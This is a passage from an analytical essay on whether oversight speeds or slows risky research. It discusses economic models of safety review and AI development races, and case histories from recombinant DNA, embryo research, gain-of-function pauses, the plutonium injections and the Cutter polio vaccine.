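The result also depends on whether one project or a whole field is making the decision. In a field of ten laboratories working at the same time, each might have a 2% chance of an accident that would halt all of them, which review would cut to 0.2%. A laboratory that considers only its own accidents would skip a three-month review, because the review would save it less than a month on average. But the chance that at least one of the ten has an accident is about 18% without review and 2% with it, so if the reviews run in parallel, the field gives up three months to save an average of nearly six. Each laboratory would prefer to skip review while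 the others do it, which is a reason for a governance body to make the rule.

The formula measures only months, so it leaves out the people an accident would hurt, who are usually the main reason for a review. It also leaves out good projects that reviewers reject or researchers take abroad, any trust that review creates among buyers, and whatever people learn from a small accident. Finally, it treats L as fixed, but a trusted agency might investigate quickly and let work resume, while a frightened one might extend the halt for years.

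### Rivals who cut safety

Competition gives laboratories a further reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but is meant to apply to any race with a large prize for coming first. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, k, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When k is large, capability matters more than taking risks.

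A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, n teams do not know any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety slightly gains a chance of winning worth se/k per unit of safety given up. It also adds to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance when s = k/(en). If k/(en) is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

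The authors also solved the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where everyone knows everything. With k set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
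| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does too, but when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams reduces the risk. The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning without cutting safety, and a leader who can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. So a governance body that made rivals publish their progress could make them more reckless, unless it also controlled what they did next.

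In all three cases the most capable team wins. The risks teams take don't change who comes first, because their rivals take them too. Forcing every team to choose complete safety would therefore prevent the disasters without changing the winner, but a rule that bound only some teams could let the others win.

The model supports the part of the first claim about reckless experiments, but only for rivals in a winner-takes-all race. It can't show whether the technology arrives sooner, because it doesn't include time, and it assumes that cutting safety gives a team an advantage. It also leaves out small accidents that delay a team, as in the break-even example. If careless teams often had to stop and rebuild, caution might sometimes win the race.

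### Waiting to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked when society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their model, the economy has many sectors, such as education or the media, and each can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With some probability, the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, each sector using the technology has a fixed chance of being unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models after finding that pupils learn less with them. The damage is proportional to the technology's power.

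People in this model learn simply by waiting. Suppose they start with a 20% belief that a disaster is in store, and that such a disaster would arrive on average after ten years. Ten quiet years bring the belief down to about 8%, and twenty bring it down to about 3%. A planner who wants the best average outcome should switch a sector to the new technology when

αN − O > bλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

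N and O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g_N and g_O. The left side is what the sector gains now by switching, where α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. On the right, b is the probability currently assigned to a disaster, λ is the rate at which one would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the loss from being stuck for good, which is the old technology's output plus the damage, δ, in excess of what the new technology produces. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people value future output than present output.

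Since b falls over time and N grows relative to O, every sector eventually switches, beginning with those where the possible damage is smallest. Adoption should typically start slowly and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

Surprisingly, faster growth in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. The effect comes from the term ρ − g_N, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate. If the discount rate is 5% and the growth rate rises from 3% to 4%, the difference falls from 2% to 1% and the damage term doubles. Faster growth makes the technology more harmful if it goes wrong, and it also means that a short delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous output still to come. The result holds only if damages are large enough that people would want to switch back after a disaster. Early on, the new technology's growing advantage can outweigh this effect.

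In the model, private firms adopt a technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for a democracy. Taxes tailored to each sector would fully correct this. If the government can't tailor its policies by sector, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

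These results concern how fast society should adopt a new technology, not whether oversight slows adoption. The model assumes that it does, and the benefit of the delay is the damage avoided. The model also assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so caution can delay use but not discovery or development. In a real industry, sales pay for research and customers find faults, so slow adoption might well slow discovery and development too.

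The assumption that people learn by waiting matters even more. Gans (2024) examined the opposite case, in which regulators discover harms by watching the technology in use, and concluded that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption can be reversed. A regulator who keeps such a product off the market for ten years learns little about its harms.

### An adaptive speed limit

People probably learn about most technologies in both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad, and both the firm and the regulator learn which as its scale grows and as time passes. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm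 than society does.

The regulator could tax the firm, ban the technology above some fixed scale or do something more complicated. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for a limit on scale that can rise in each period as the regulator learns more. For example, a company might want to release genetically altered mosquitoes, which nobody could recapture. The regulator might allow releases on ten islands in the first year, then raise the limit to fifty if the results were good or leave it at ten if they were worrying. Waiting also helps, because some effects on other species might take several seasons to appear, regardless of the number of islands. Below the limit, the company may go as slowly as it likes without penalty.

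The limit should follow the path that the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however keen on risk it is within the model's bounds. Part of the proof is that if the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no policy can beat the regulator's own preferred path. If the firm knows more and goes slower than the limit, the slowdown is good for society, because even a firm that cares too little about harm has found reason to be cautious.

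The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A regulator may announce a strict rule and then abandon it once the technology has spread, and firms that expect this will plan for it. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive limit is the only one of the policies with the best guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to replace. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a related idea, a waiting period between generations of AI models.

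Slowness can also help by giving people time to develop laws or vaccines that make a bad technology less harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that they can add this effect to the model without changing the main result.

However, a rule that guarantees a worst-case outcome can give worse results in ordinary cases. The model also includes only one firm and perfect enforcement. If several firms competed, one just below the limit might cut safety in ways that a cap on scale wouldn't prevent, and a firm in another country might ignore the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

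They also judge, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The second reason is a fair example of learning by doing. The first is weaker, because the absence of harm so far is little evidence of safety, as with the four successful reactor start-ups.

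### The missing quantities

Theory can't settle whether oversight speeds up or slows down a technology, because the answer can depend on small differences in facts. In the break-even example with p at 10% and q at 1%, review loses time if the halt would last 33 months and saves time if it would last 34. Gans's advice is the opposite of Acemoglu and Lensman's, largely because they disagree about how regulators learn, which probably varies by technology. Records of past halts can give a rough estimate of L, and studies of approval times can give a fairly good estimate of d. The probabilities p and q are the hardest to estimate, because the accidents that review prevents can't be counted.

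## Genetics and embryo research under review bodies

### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Researchers can put the joined DNA into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and sometimes make the protein it codes for. The halt left an unusually full record of how long it lasted and what people did during it. A single history like this can show the order of events and sometimes how a rule changed someone's plans, but not what such rules do on average. Historians have also studied this case so closely because it was unusual.

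The restraint began in 1971, when Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford to object to a planned experiment. Berg's laboratory intended to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that step indefinitely. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found an easy way to join DNA and copy it in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do such experiments.

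In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a toxin or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee asked researchers only to think carefully before using other animal DNA in this way. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of the controversy, recounts it in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

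About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They voted overwhelmingly to end the pause and replace it with safeguards that grew stricter with the supposed danger. These included physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die if they escaped. Four or five people voted against the final statement, among them James Watson, who had helped write the 1974 appeal. The new NIH committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

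The NIH published full guidelines in the summer of 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, which was close to ordinary practice, to P4, which resembled a germ-warfare laboratory. The NIH did not substantively relax the rules until the end of 1978, and by about 1982 it had left the remaining oversight to local institutions.

| Experiments | Restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| New toxins or antibiotic resistance in bacteria; DNA from animal viruses | Voluntary halt, then containment rules, with some experiments still forbidden | Halt of about seven months, July 1974 to February 1975 |
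| Other animal DNA | No halt; containment rules from February 1975 | Nearly four years of strict rules |
| Natural human DNA | P4 laboratories only, under the 1976 guidelines | About two and a half years |
| Synthetic DNA | Outside the guidelines | None |

*Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) describes a two-year moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson's dates don't support that, although some laboratories may have waited for the final guidelines before starting. Stern also notes that methods for reading DNA and for building genes from chemicals advanced considerably in those years. The best-known artificial gene of 1976 had taken nine years to make, so most of that work came before the pause and can't be credited to effort the pause redirected.

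LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure, and as a former member he had some reason to be kind to the committee. He attributes some of the delay to a flaw that a better rule would have avoided. The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for changing them, so proposals to relax a rule could look like attempts to break it. A conference in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, which had been one of the main fears, but the NIH took more than a year to loosen the rules substantially. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive limit, which rises as the regulator learns, is designed to avoid this kind of delay.

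Fredrickson writes in the memoir that the rules also "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because many of the experiments they forbade would have shown whether the danger was real. Gans favours faster adoption in this situation.

None of the feared accidents happened. The strict rules explain little of this, because research expanded enormously after the NIH relaxed them and there were still no such accidents. In the break-even formula, *p* turned out to be tiny, so review took more time than it saved. But nobody could have known this in 1974. Walters argues that caution was sensible on the evidence then available, and that scientists earned public trust by warning of the danger before anyone had proved it.

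It is debatable whether they earned trust. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to control the research but passed none, and from 1979 a larger and more varied NIH committee continued as the main overseer. That suggests trust, but critics could reply that the 1974 appeal had alarmed Congress in the first place. Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". The controversy also took up scientists' time, which a count of delayed experiments leaves out. By 1977 it left Berg hardly any time for research, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), and Fredrickson estimated that it took up at least half of his own time from 1976 to 1978.

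The NIH both funded the research and regulated it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors. Walters thinks that in theory the two jobs are better kept apart. In this case, however, combining them made the guidelines enforceable, because most laboratories depended on federal grants and could lose them by breaking the rules. Companies had no such grants, so the NIH could not penalize them in this way.

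### The race to make human insulin

In the late 1970s people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cattle, and several groups hoped to get bacteria to make the human version. Walter Gilbert led a group at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Both groups copied the insulin gene from natural genetic material, beginning with rats. Their commercial rival was Genentech, which Boyer founded in April 1976 with Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist. Genentech paid chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles to build the human gene out of chemicals, and the guidelines didn't cover synthetic genes.

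The UCSF group was the first to put the rat gene into bacteria, early in 1977, but it broke the rules. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher in Goodman's laboratory, had used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, writes that the group discovered the breach on 4 February but kept studying the bacteria until early March. It then destroyed them and repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid. Its published paper didn't mention the first attempt. The group finished the second experiment only three weeks after the NIH certified the plasmid, and some people suspected that it hadn't been done as described. The rule delayed UCSF by a few months at most. The episode also suggests that the rules restrained people less than they appear to on paper, and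 an observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Gilbert's group lost time because a graduate student's method of getting bacteria to make the protein didn't work. At the end of 1977 Gilbert replaced him with a more experienced researcher, and about six months later the group had bacteria making a form of rat insulin. The group needed a P4 laboratory to repeat this with human DNA. Biogen, a new company Gilbert was involved with, arranged for the group to work for a month at Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment.

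The researchers flew to England with what Gilbert called "a laboratory in a kit". In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he describes changing all their clothes, showering on the way in and out, and keeping gas masks at hand. They failed because, according to Stern, somebody had contaminated their genetic material while preparing for the journey. They found out after doing much of the work, with too little of the month left to start again. Ullrich went to a French laboratory owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, where the rules were slightly looser, but his material was also contaminated.

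On 24 August 1978 the Genentech team got bacteria to make the two chains of human insulin and joined them. The team had spliced the genes in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. Eli Lilly signed a contract with the company soon afterwards and put the insulin on sale in 1983.

Yi argues the race might have ended differently without Asilomar. Boyer had watched the rules disrupt other people's projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so he turned to synthetic genes. Arthur Riggs, a City of Hope scientist, later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". His account is good evidence of a mechanism because he was a participant and says the rules affected a particular decision.

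Other evidence in Stern's account suggests that the rules mattered less to the result. Riggs and his colleague Keiichi Itakura had already made a short piece of synthetic DNA work in bacteria with Boyer's help, and they asked the NIH to fund the next step while they were negotiating with Genentech. They would probably have pursued synthetic genes under any rules. Genentech would have gone bankrupt without a product, so it concentrated on insulin, while the university groups also had students to train and wanted to know how natural genes work. Rutter called the synthetic route "a chemical challenge, not a biological challenge". Harvard did not have rat insulin until the summer of 1978, a month or two before Genentech had human insulin, so Gilbert would have had to work very fast to win even with a suitable laboratory nearby.

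So the rules help explain why Genentech chose its method, and why a contaminated sample ended Gilbert's attempt when it might otherwise have delayed him by only a few weeks. They explain less about the order in which the groups finished. They seem to have delayed study of the natural human gene, which researchers isolated only in late 1979, after the NIH had relaxed the guidelines. But they probably did little to delay the medicine, and may even have sped it up by steering Boyer to the quicker method.

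Gilbert told Harvard's student newspaper that Genentech's method was inefficient and would work only for small genes (Gil, 1978, *A Scientific Race*). Leaving synthetic genes out of the guidelines made sense for safety, because the NIH was worried about unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA, and a chemist who builds a gene knows every part of it. The rule therefore pushed Genentech towards work that was safer as well as faster. Stern warns against generalising from this race, because it took place at an exceptional moment and everyone agreed on what the prize was.

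### Cambridge, Massachusetts

While the NIH was finishing its guidelines, Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge. On 8 June 1976 a local weekly, the *Boston Phoenix*, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing. In July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work, and later extended it by three months.

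The council also appointed a review board of citizens, including clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council made nearly all the board's recommendations law in February. The ordinance banned P4 work and required all other work to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever was paying for it. It also required safety training for workers and gave laboratory technicians a seat on the committees that reviewed experiments, as the National Library of Medicine notes.

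University scientists found the ordinance a burden. "We need to be cloning now," wrote David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who wanted to do experiments that the NIH allowed but Cambridge did not. Harvard's biologists had to borrow space at MIT or further away until their own P3 laboratory opened on 31 October 1978. Building work accounts for some of that wait, but the moratorium and the hearings probably lengthened it.

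Yet Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the country's most restrictive biosafety ordinance was unexpectedly good for business and anchored the industry there. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) uses company and city records to trace how this could have happened.

When Biogen was looking for an American laboratory in 1980, one of its investors warned that the Cambridge biohazard committee would limit what the company could do, and suggested neighbouring cities. But Biogen found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in Malden were uneasy about its work. Biogen concluded in an internal document that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while the surrounding towns were uncertain. When it applied to Cambridge, officials discovered that they had repealed the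 1977 ordinance by mistake, and Biogen helped them write a new one. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted an annual review of its permit, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building and didn't want the city to be able to close it a year later. The council passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one.

The Genetics Institute, another company with Harvard founders, tried other cities before Cambridge. It chose a building in Somerville, which had no ordinance, and 200 residents turned up to question it. The city refused a permit and began to consider a ban. The company then moved to Boston, where a neighbourhood already angry about a hospital power station organised against it, and the city wrote an ordinance. The company settled in Cambridge in 1982.

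Venture capitalists would pay for scientists but not for buildings, so companies borrowed from banks to build laboratories, which could cost four times as much as ordinary offices. Lenders worried that public opposition might stop a half-finished project, and some asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had been through the city's approval process. The local industry association later wrote a model ordinance based on Cambridge's and urged other towns to adopt it. By 2024, 90 communities in the area had their own rules.

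The rival explanation is that the companies came to Cambridge for Harvard and MIT, which would have been there with or without an ordinance. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) acknowledges that local professors helped found several of the companies and that the area was full of talent. Scheffler's own documents support this explanation. Biogen's American advisers thought being close to MIT or Harvard was "of key importance", and the founders of the Genetics Institute wanted to be within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport.

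The universities explain why the companies wanted to be in the Boston area, while the ordinance may explain why they chose Cambridge over Somerville, which is just as close to Harvard. No nearby city offered them freedom from both rules and angry residents, so they were comparing known rules with the threat of unknown ones.

Companies in California did have something like that option, and some took it. Genentech went to industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared that other towns would demand regulation. Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, next to Berkeley, and when Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed, hoping nobody would enforce them. In 1982 *The New York Times* attributed the industry's rapid early growth in California to looser regulation. Since the industry flourished in both places, strict local rules can't have been necessary for its growth.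 They also can't have been very harmful, at least once the NIH had relaxed the guidelines they were based on.

The number of ordinances doesn't measure their effect, because many towns passed them to attract an industry that was already growing. The Cambridge records support the narrower claim that where the public is already alarmed, a company may prefer a strict rule that is settled to a lenient one that might change.

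The ordinance didn't prevent every accident. In June 1982, while Biogen was negotiating to expand, a technician there poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The bacteria were harmless, but the company's president sampled water from the sewers and answered questions from city officials. The expansion went ahead, and the pilot plant opened the following year.

### Embryo research in Britain

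Robert Edwards, a physiologist at Cambridge University, announced in 1969 that he had fertilised human eggs outside the body. He was working with Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, near Manchester, who collected the eggs by keyhole surgery. In 1971 they asked the Medical Research Council, the British government's funder of medical research, for long-term support and facilities near Cambridge, but the council turned them down.

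Martin Johnson, Sarah Franklin and colleagues examined the council's files for a 2010 article on the decision. They found that its advisers wanted experiments on monkeys first, because they feared that the babies might be abnormal. The advisers also doubted that surgery on women was justified for research. Apart from safety, the council regarded limiting births as more urgent than treating infertility, and some advisers disliked the publicity that the two men attracted.

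The refusal didn't stop the work, because no law forbade it and private donors paid for it. Edwards and his colleague Jean Purdy travelled back and forth across England to a small hospital in Oldham. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born on 25 July 1978. Kay Elder and Martin Johnson later counted 112 attempted embryo transfers in the team's notebooks. These led to five pregnancies and two live births.

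More money and a laboratory close to the patients would surely have helped, but it is hard to say by how much. Many of the failures had biological causes that nobody yet understood. The hormones the team gave patients, for example, seem to have interfered with pregnancy, and Brown's mother conceived in a natural cycle without them. With better facilities, the team might have discovered this a year or two earlier. Nobody else had managed an IVF birth before Brown's, even in countries where the Medical Research Council had no say. After the birth, the council began to support research on human embryos.

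In 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a limit of 14 days on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory. Parliament took six years to act on the report. In February 1985 a bill to ban all embryo research won its first main vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, and failed only because it ran out of time.

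Scientists used those years to show what the research was for. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985, without waiting for a law. Alan Handyside and his colleagues in London worked under this arrangement as they learned to test embryos for inherited diseases before pregnancy. They reported the first pregnancies in April 1990, a few days before the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research. Their paper gave supporters a medical benefit to point to, though it would be an overstatement to say it changed the result. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began issuing licences in 1991.

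For about 25 years the 14-day limit barely restricted research, because scientists couldn't keep embryos alive for nearly that long. A study of the rule's effect in 2000 would have found none. The limit became a serious restraint in 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of it. In 2024 the HFEA proposed extending it to 28 days.

Licensing can also be fairly quick when the law is clear. Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied in September 2015 to edit genes in embryos that would not be implanted. The HFEA approved the work on 1 February 2016, less than five months later, and her team published its results in 2017. The licence did not allow her to start a pregnancy, a step that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui took in secret.

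### Mitochondrial donation

Britain took much longer to allow a new technique to be used in patients. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a little DNA of their own, and a mother with faulty mitochondria can pass on a fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. A team at Newcastle got a licence to study this in 2005, but the law forbade using such embryos to start a pregnancy until Parliament lifted the ban in February 2015, after several scientific reviews and a public consultation.

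The HFEA approved cautious clinical use in December 2016 and licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017. It then considered each patient separately and gave the first approvals in 2018. In July 2025 the team reported eight births to seven women. The babies were healthy, and the share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the level that usually causes disease.

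A doctor outside this system succeeded first. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, used a version of the technique in Mexico to treat a Jordanian couple, and their son was born in April 2016. He told *New Scientist* that in Mexico "there are no rules". American regulators couldn't have approved the treatment, because in December 2015 Congress had barred them from considering it.

The comparison supports the speed part of the first popular claim, at least for the first use in a patient. It is less clear that the unregulated route was a faster way to find out whether the treatment works. Zhang's case produced one child, whose parents declined long-term testing unless there was a medical need. The Newcastle team planned from the start to follow its patients' children, and had eight to report on. If the goal is a treatment that other doctors can use with confidence, the slower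 programme may have made more progress.

Oversight caused only part of the delay to mitochondrial donation in Britain. The Newcastle team also spent years improving the technique on embryos, and the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted fertility treatment. The British system also made the treatment possible, since Newcastle could not legally have offered it without the 2015 change in the law. The American ban, by contrast, simply pushed the treatment abroad.

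### Pauses in gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a germ in ways that may help it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters hope to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic, while critics fear that an altered strain might escape and start one. In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous germs in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for such work on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

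Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Several of the MERS researchers were trying to adapt the virus to mice so they could test treatments. The pause had therefore stopped work with an obvious medical use, and officials needed time to separate it from the experiments that worried them.

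The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and instead had a health department panel review each risky project. The panel's first approvals, for two influenza projects, became public only in February 2019. Those researchers' work was interrupted for more than four years, including the three-year pause. This was longer than the worst delay in the recombinant DNA case, although it affected far fewer people.

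On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a stricter policy, which would end the pause. He also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries he judged to have too little oversight. By July the NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might fall under the order, including some on tuberculosis, which the 2014 pause had not covered. The deadline passed in September without the new policy. Researchers therefore faced a halt without knowing which experiments the final rules would allow.

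These figures measure how much work stopped, but not how many discoveries the pauses delayed or whether researchers found safer ways to answer the same questions. The pauses applied only to federal funding, so private and foreign laboratories could continue. The effect of the pauses on safety is even harder to judge because, as with the four reactor start-ups, a few years without an accident would have been likely even without them.

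## Dangerous experiments under weak oversight

Biologists' fears about recombinant DNA never came true, so that case shows little about how much a real accident damages a field. In four other well-known cases, researchers or companies hurt people or took serious risks with them. People often cite these cases to show that weak oversight is fast and reckless. A case supports the claim about speed only if oversight was weak and this saved time. Even then, the harm may have delayed the field by more time than weak oversight saved.

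### The plutonium injections

In August 1944, Don Mastick, a chemist at the Los Alamos atomic bomb laboratory, swallowed some plutonium when a vial burst in his face. His doctor could not tell how much stayed in his body, which was an urgent problem because hundreds of workers would soon be handling the metal. Between 1945 and 1947, researchers injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, none of whom could benefit medically, and measured how much they excreted.

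The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994, concluded that the patients probably hadn't consented. Sixteen of their charts still existed at the time of an official inquiry in 1974. Only one contained any evidence of consent, and it belonged to the one patient injected after the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began requiring consent in April 1947.

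J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, endorsed the experiments, and army doctors arranged them. The project had strong oversight to direct its work, but nobody had the job of protecting the patients.

The work moved fast. According to Moss and Eckhardt's *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments* (1995), the first injection took place on 10 April 1945, barely two weeks after Los Alamos asked for it. The laboratory was preparing to test a plutonium bomb in July, and its researchers thought they had no time for more animal experiments.

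The injections also helped researchers improve their test for plutonium in workers. To estimate how much a worker was carrying, they divided the amount in a day's urine by the fraction that the body excretes each day. Animal experiments had suggested a fraction of 0.01%, but the first patient's rate levelled off at about 0.02%. If a worker passed 0.0001 micrograms a day, the animal rate implied 1 microgram in the body, which was the working limit Los Alamos adopted that spring, while the patient's rate implied half that. One patient, whose kidneys may not have worked normally, was a poor basis for a standard, but the later injections helped researchers build a better model. ACHRE found that laboratories were still using the resulting method, with small changes, fifty years later.

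Deceiving the patients probably saved very little time. In 1944 doctors at the University of Rochester wanted to do a similar study with polonium, another radioactive metal. They outlined the problem to patients and chose five of the volunteers. Plutonium was secret and polonium at first was not, but the doctors who injected plutonium could have withheld the metal's name and still explained that the injection wasn't a treatment. Yesley (1995) argues in *"Ethical Harm" and the Plutonium Injection Experiments* that most of the patients, or others in their place, would have agreed. Yesley was a lawyer at Los Alamos and may not have been impartial, but ACHRE also found letters from people offering themselves for radiation research. The speed came mainly from the war and the resources behind the bomb.

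Secrecy then slowed the spread of the results. In 1947 an AEC official advised against releasing a report on two of the patients, because it could expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit". A fuller report from 1950 became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, but according to ACHRE the public couldn't get it until 1971.

ACHRE could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone. The researchers had tried to limit the risk of cancer by choosing patients they expected to die before cancer could develop, but doctors had misdiagnosed some of them. A house painter given six months to live survived almost 21 years. A related experiment at Rochester was plainly more dangerous, because its purpose was to find the lowest dose of uranium that would cause detectable harm.

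The injections did no visible damage to the field at the time because hardly anyone knew about them. They became a national scandal only after a newspaper identified some of the patients in 1993. In its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, ACHRE suggested that the greatest harm from such experiments might be the distrust they left behind. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much the distrust delayed later research.

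The AEC ran a much more careful programme in the same years. It supplied radioactive isotopes to hospitals, which used small amounts as tracers to follow processes in the body. From 1947 a private institution that wanted to use isotopes in people had to set up a local committee to review the risks, and an AEC subcommittee then checked the application. As ACHRE describes, the subcommittee made one research team lower the dose it planned to give children. It also threatened to cut off a company that had skipped the review. As some uses became routine, it handed more decisions to local committees.

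Thousands of experiments were done under this system, and they contributed to new treatments and ways to find tumours. So prior review was at least compatible with rapid research. But it dealt with physical risk and did little to enforce consent.

Radiation from external sources had no equivalent review. ACHRE found that some patients who received it over their whole bodies suffered radiation sickness and died soon afterwards. It isn't fair to compare these outcomes with those of reviewed research, because the patients were already seriously ill and their doses were far larger than tracer doses. Some patients who received radioactive gallium, an isotope, also died soon after treatment.

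### The Cutter incident

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. On 12 April 1955 scientists announced that a huge trial had found it safe and effective. The American government licensed it the same day, after its advisers had talked for about two and a half hours. Within two weeks doctors were reporting polio in recently vaccinated children. Investigators traced most of the cases to Cutter Laboratories, one of six licensed manufacturers, which had released lots containing live virus.

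Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April. The live virus infected about 200,000 people, paralysed around 164 and killed 10, according to *Press release statement by the president about the polio vaccine situation* on the US National Archives' DocsTeach site. *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*, a book review from the vaccine alliance Gavi, gives the same figures for paralysis and death but 220,000 for mild infections. Roos, writing for the History Channel, counts 11 deaths. Many victims were unvaccinated and caught the virus from a vaccinated child.

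Oversight of the factories was weak. The advisers knew a great deal about the vaccine, because about 1.8 million children had taken part in the trial, but they knew much less about how well the factories made it. For the trial, three separate laboratories had tested every lot, and each manufacturer had to make 11 good lots in a row. The government dropped both requirements for commercial vaccine and relied mainly on the companies' own tests. Companies did not have to report failed lots, and Cutter had been throwing some away. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen monkeys become paralysed after injections of Cutter's vaccine, but her warning never reached the advisers.

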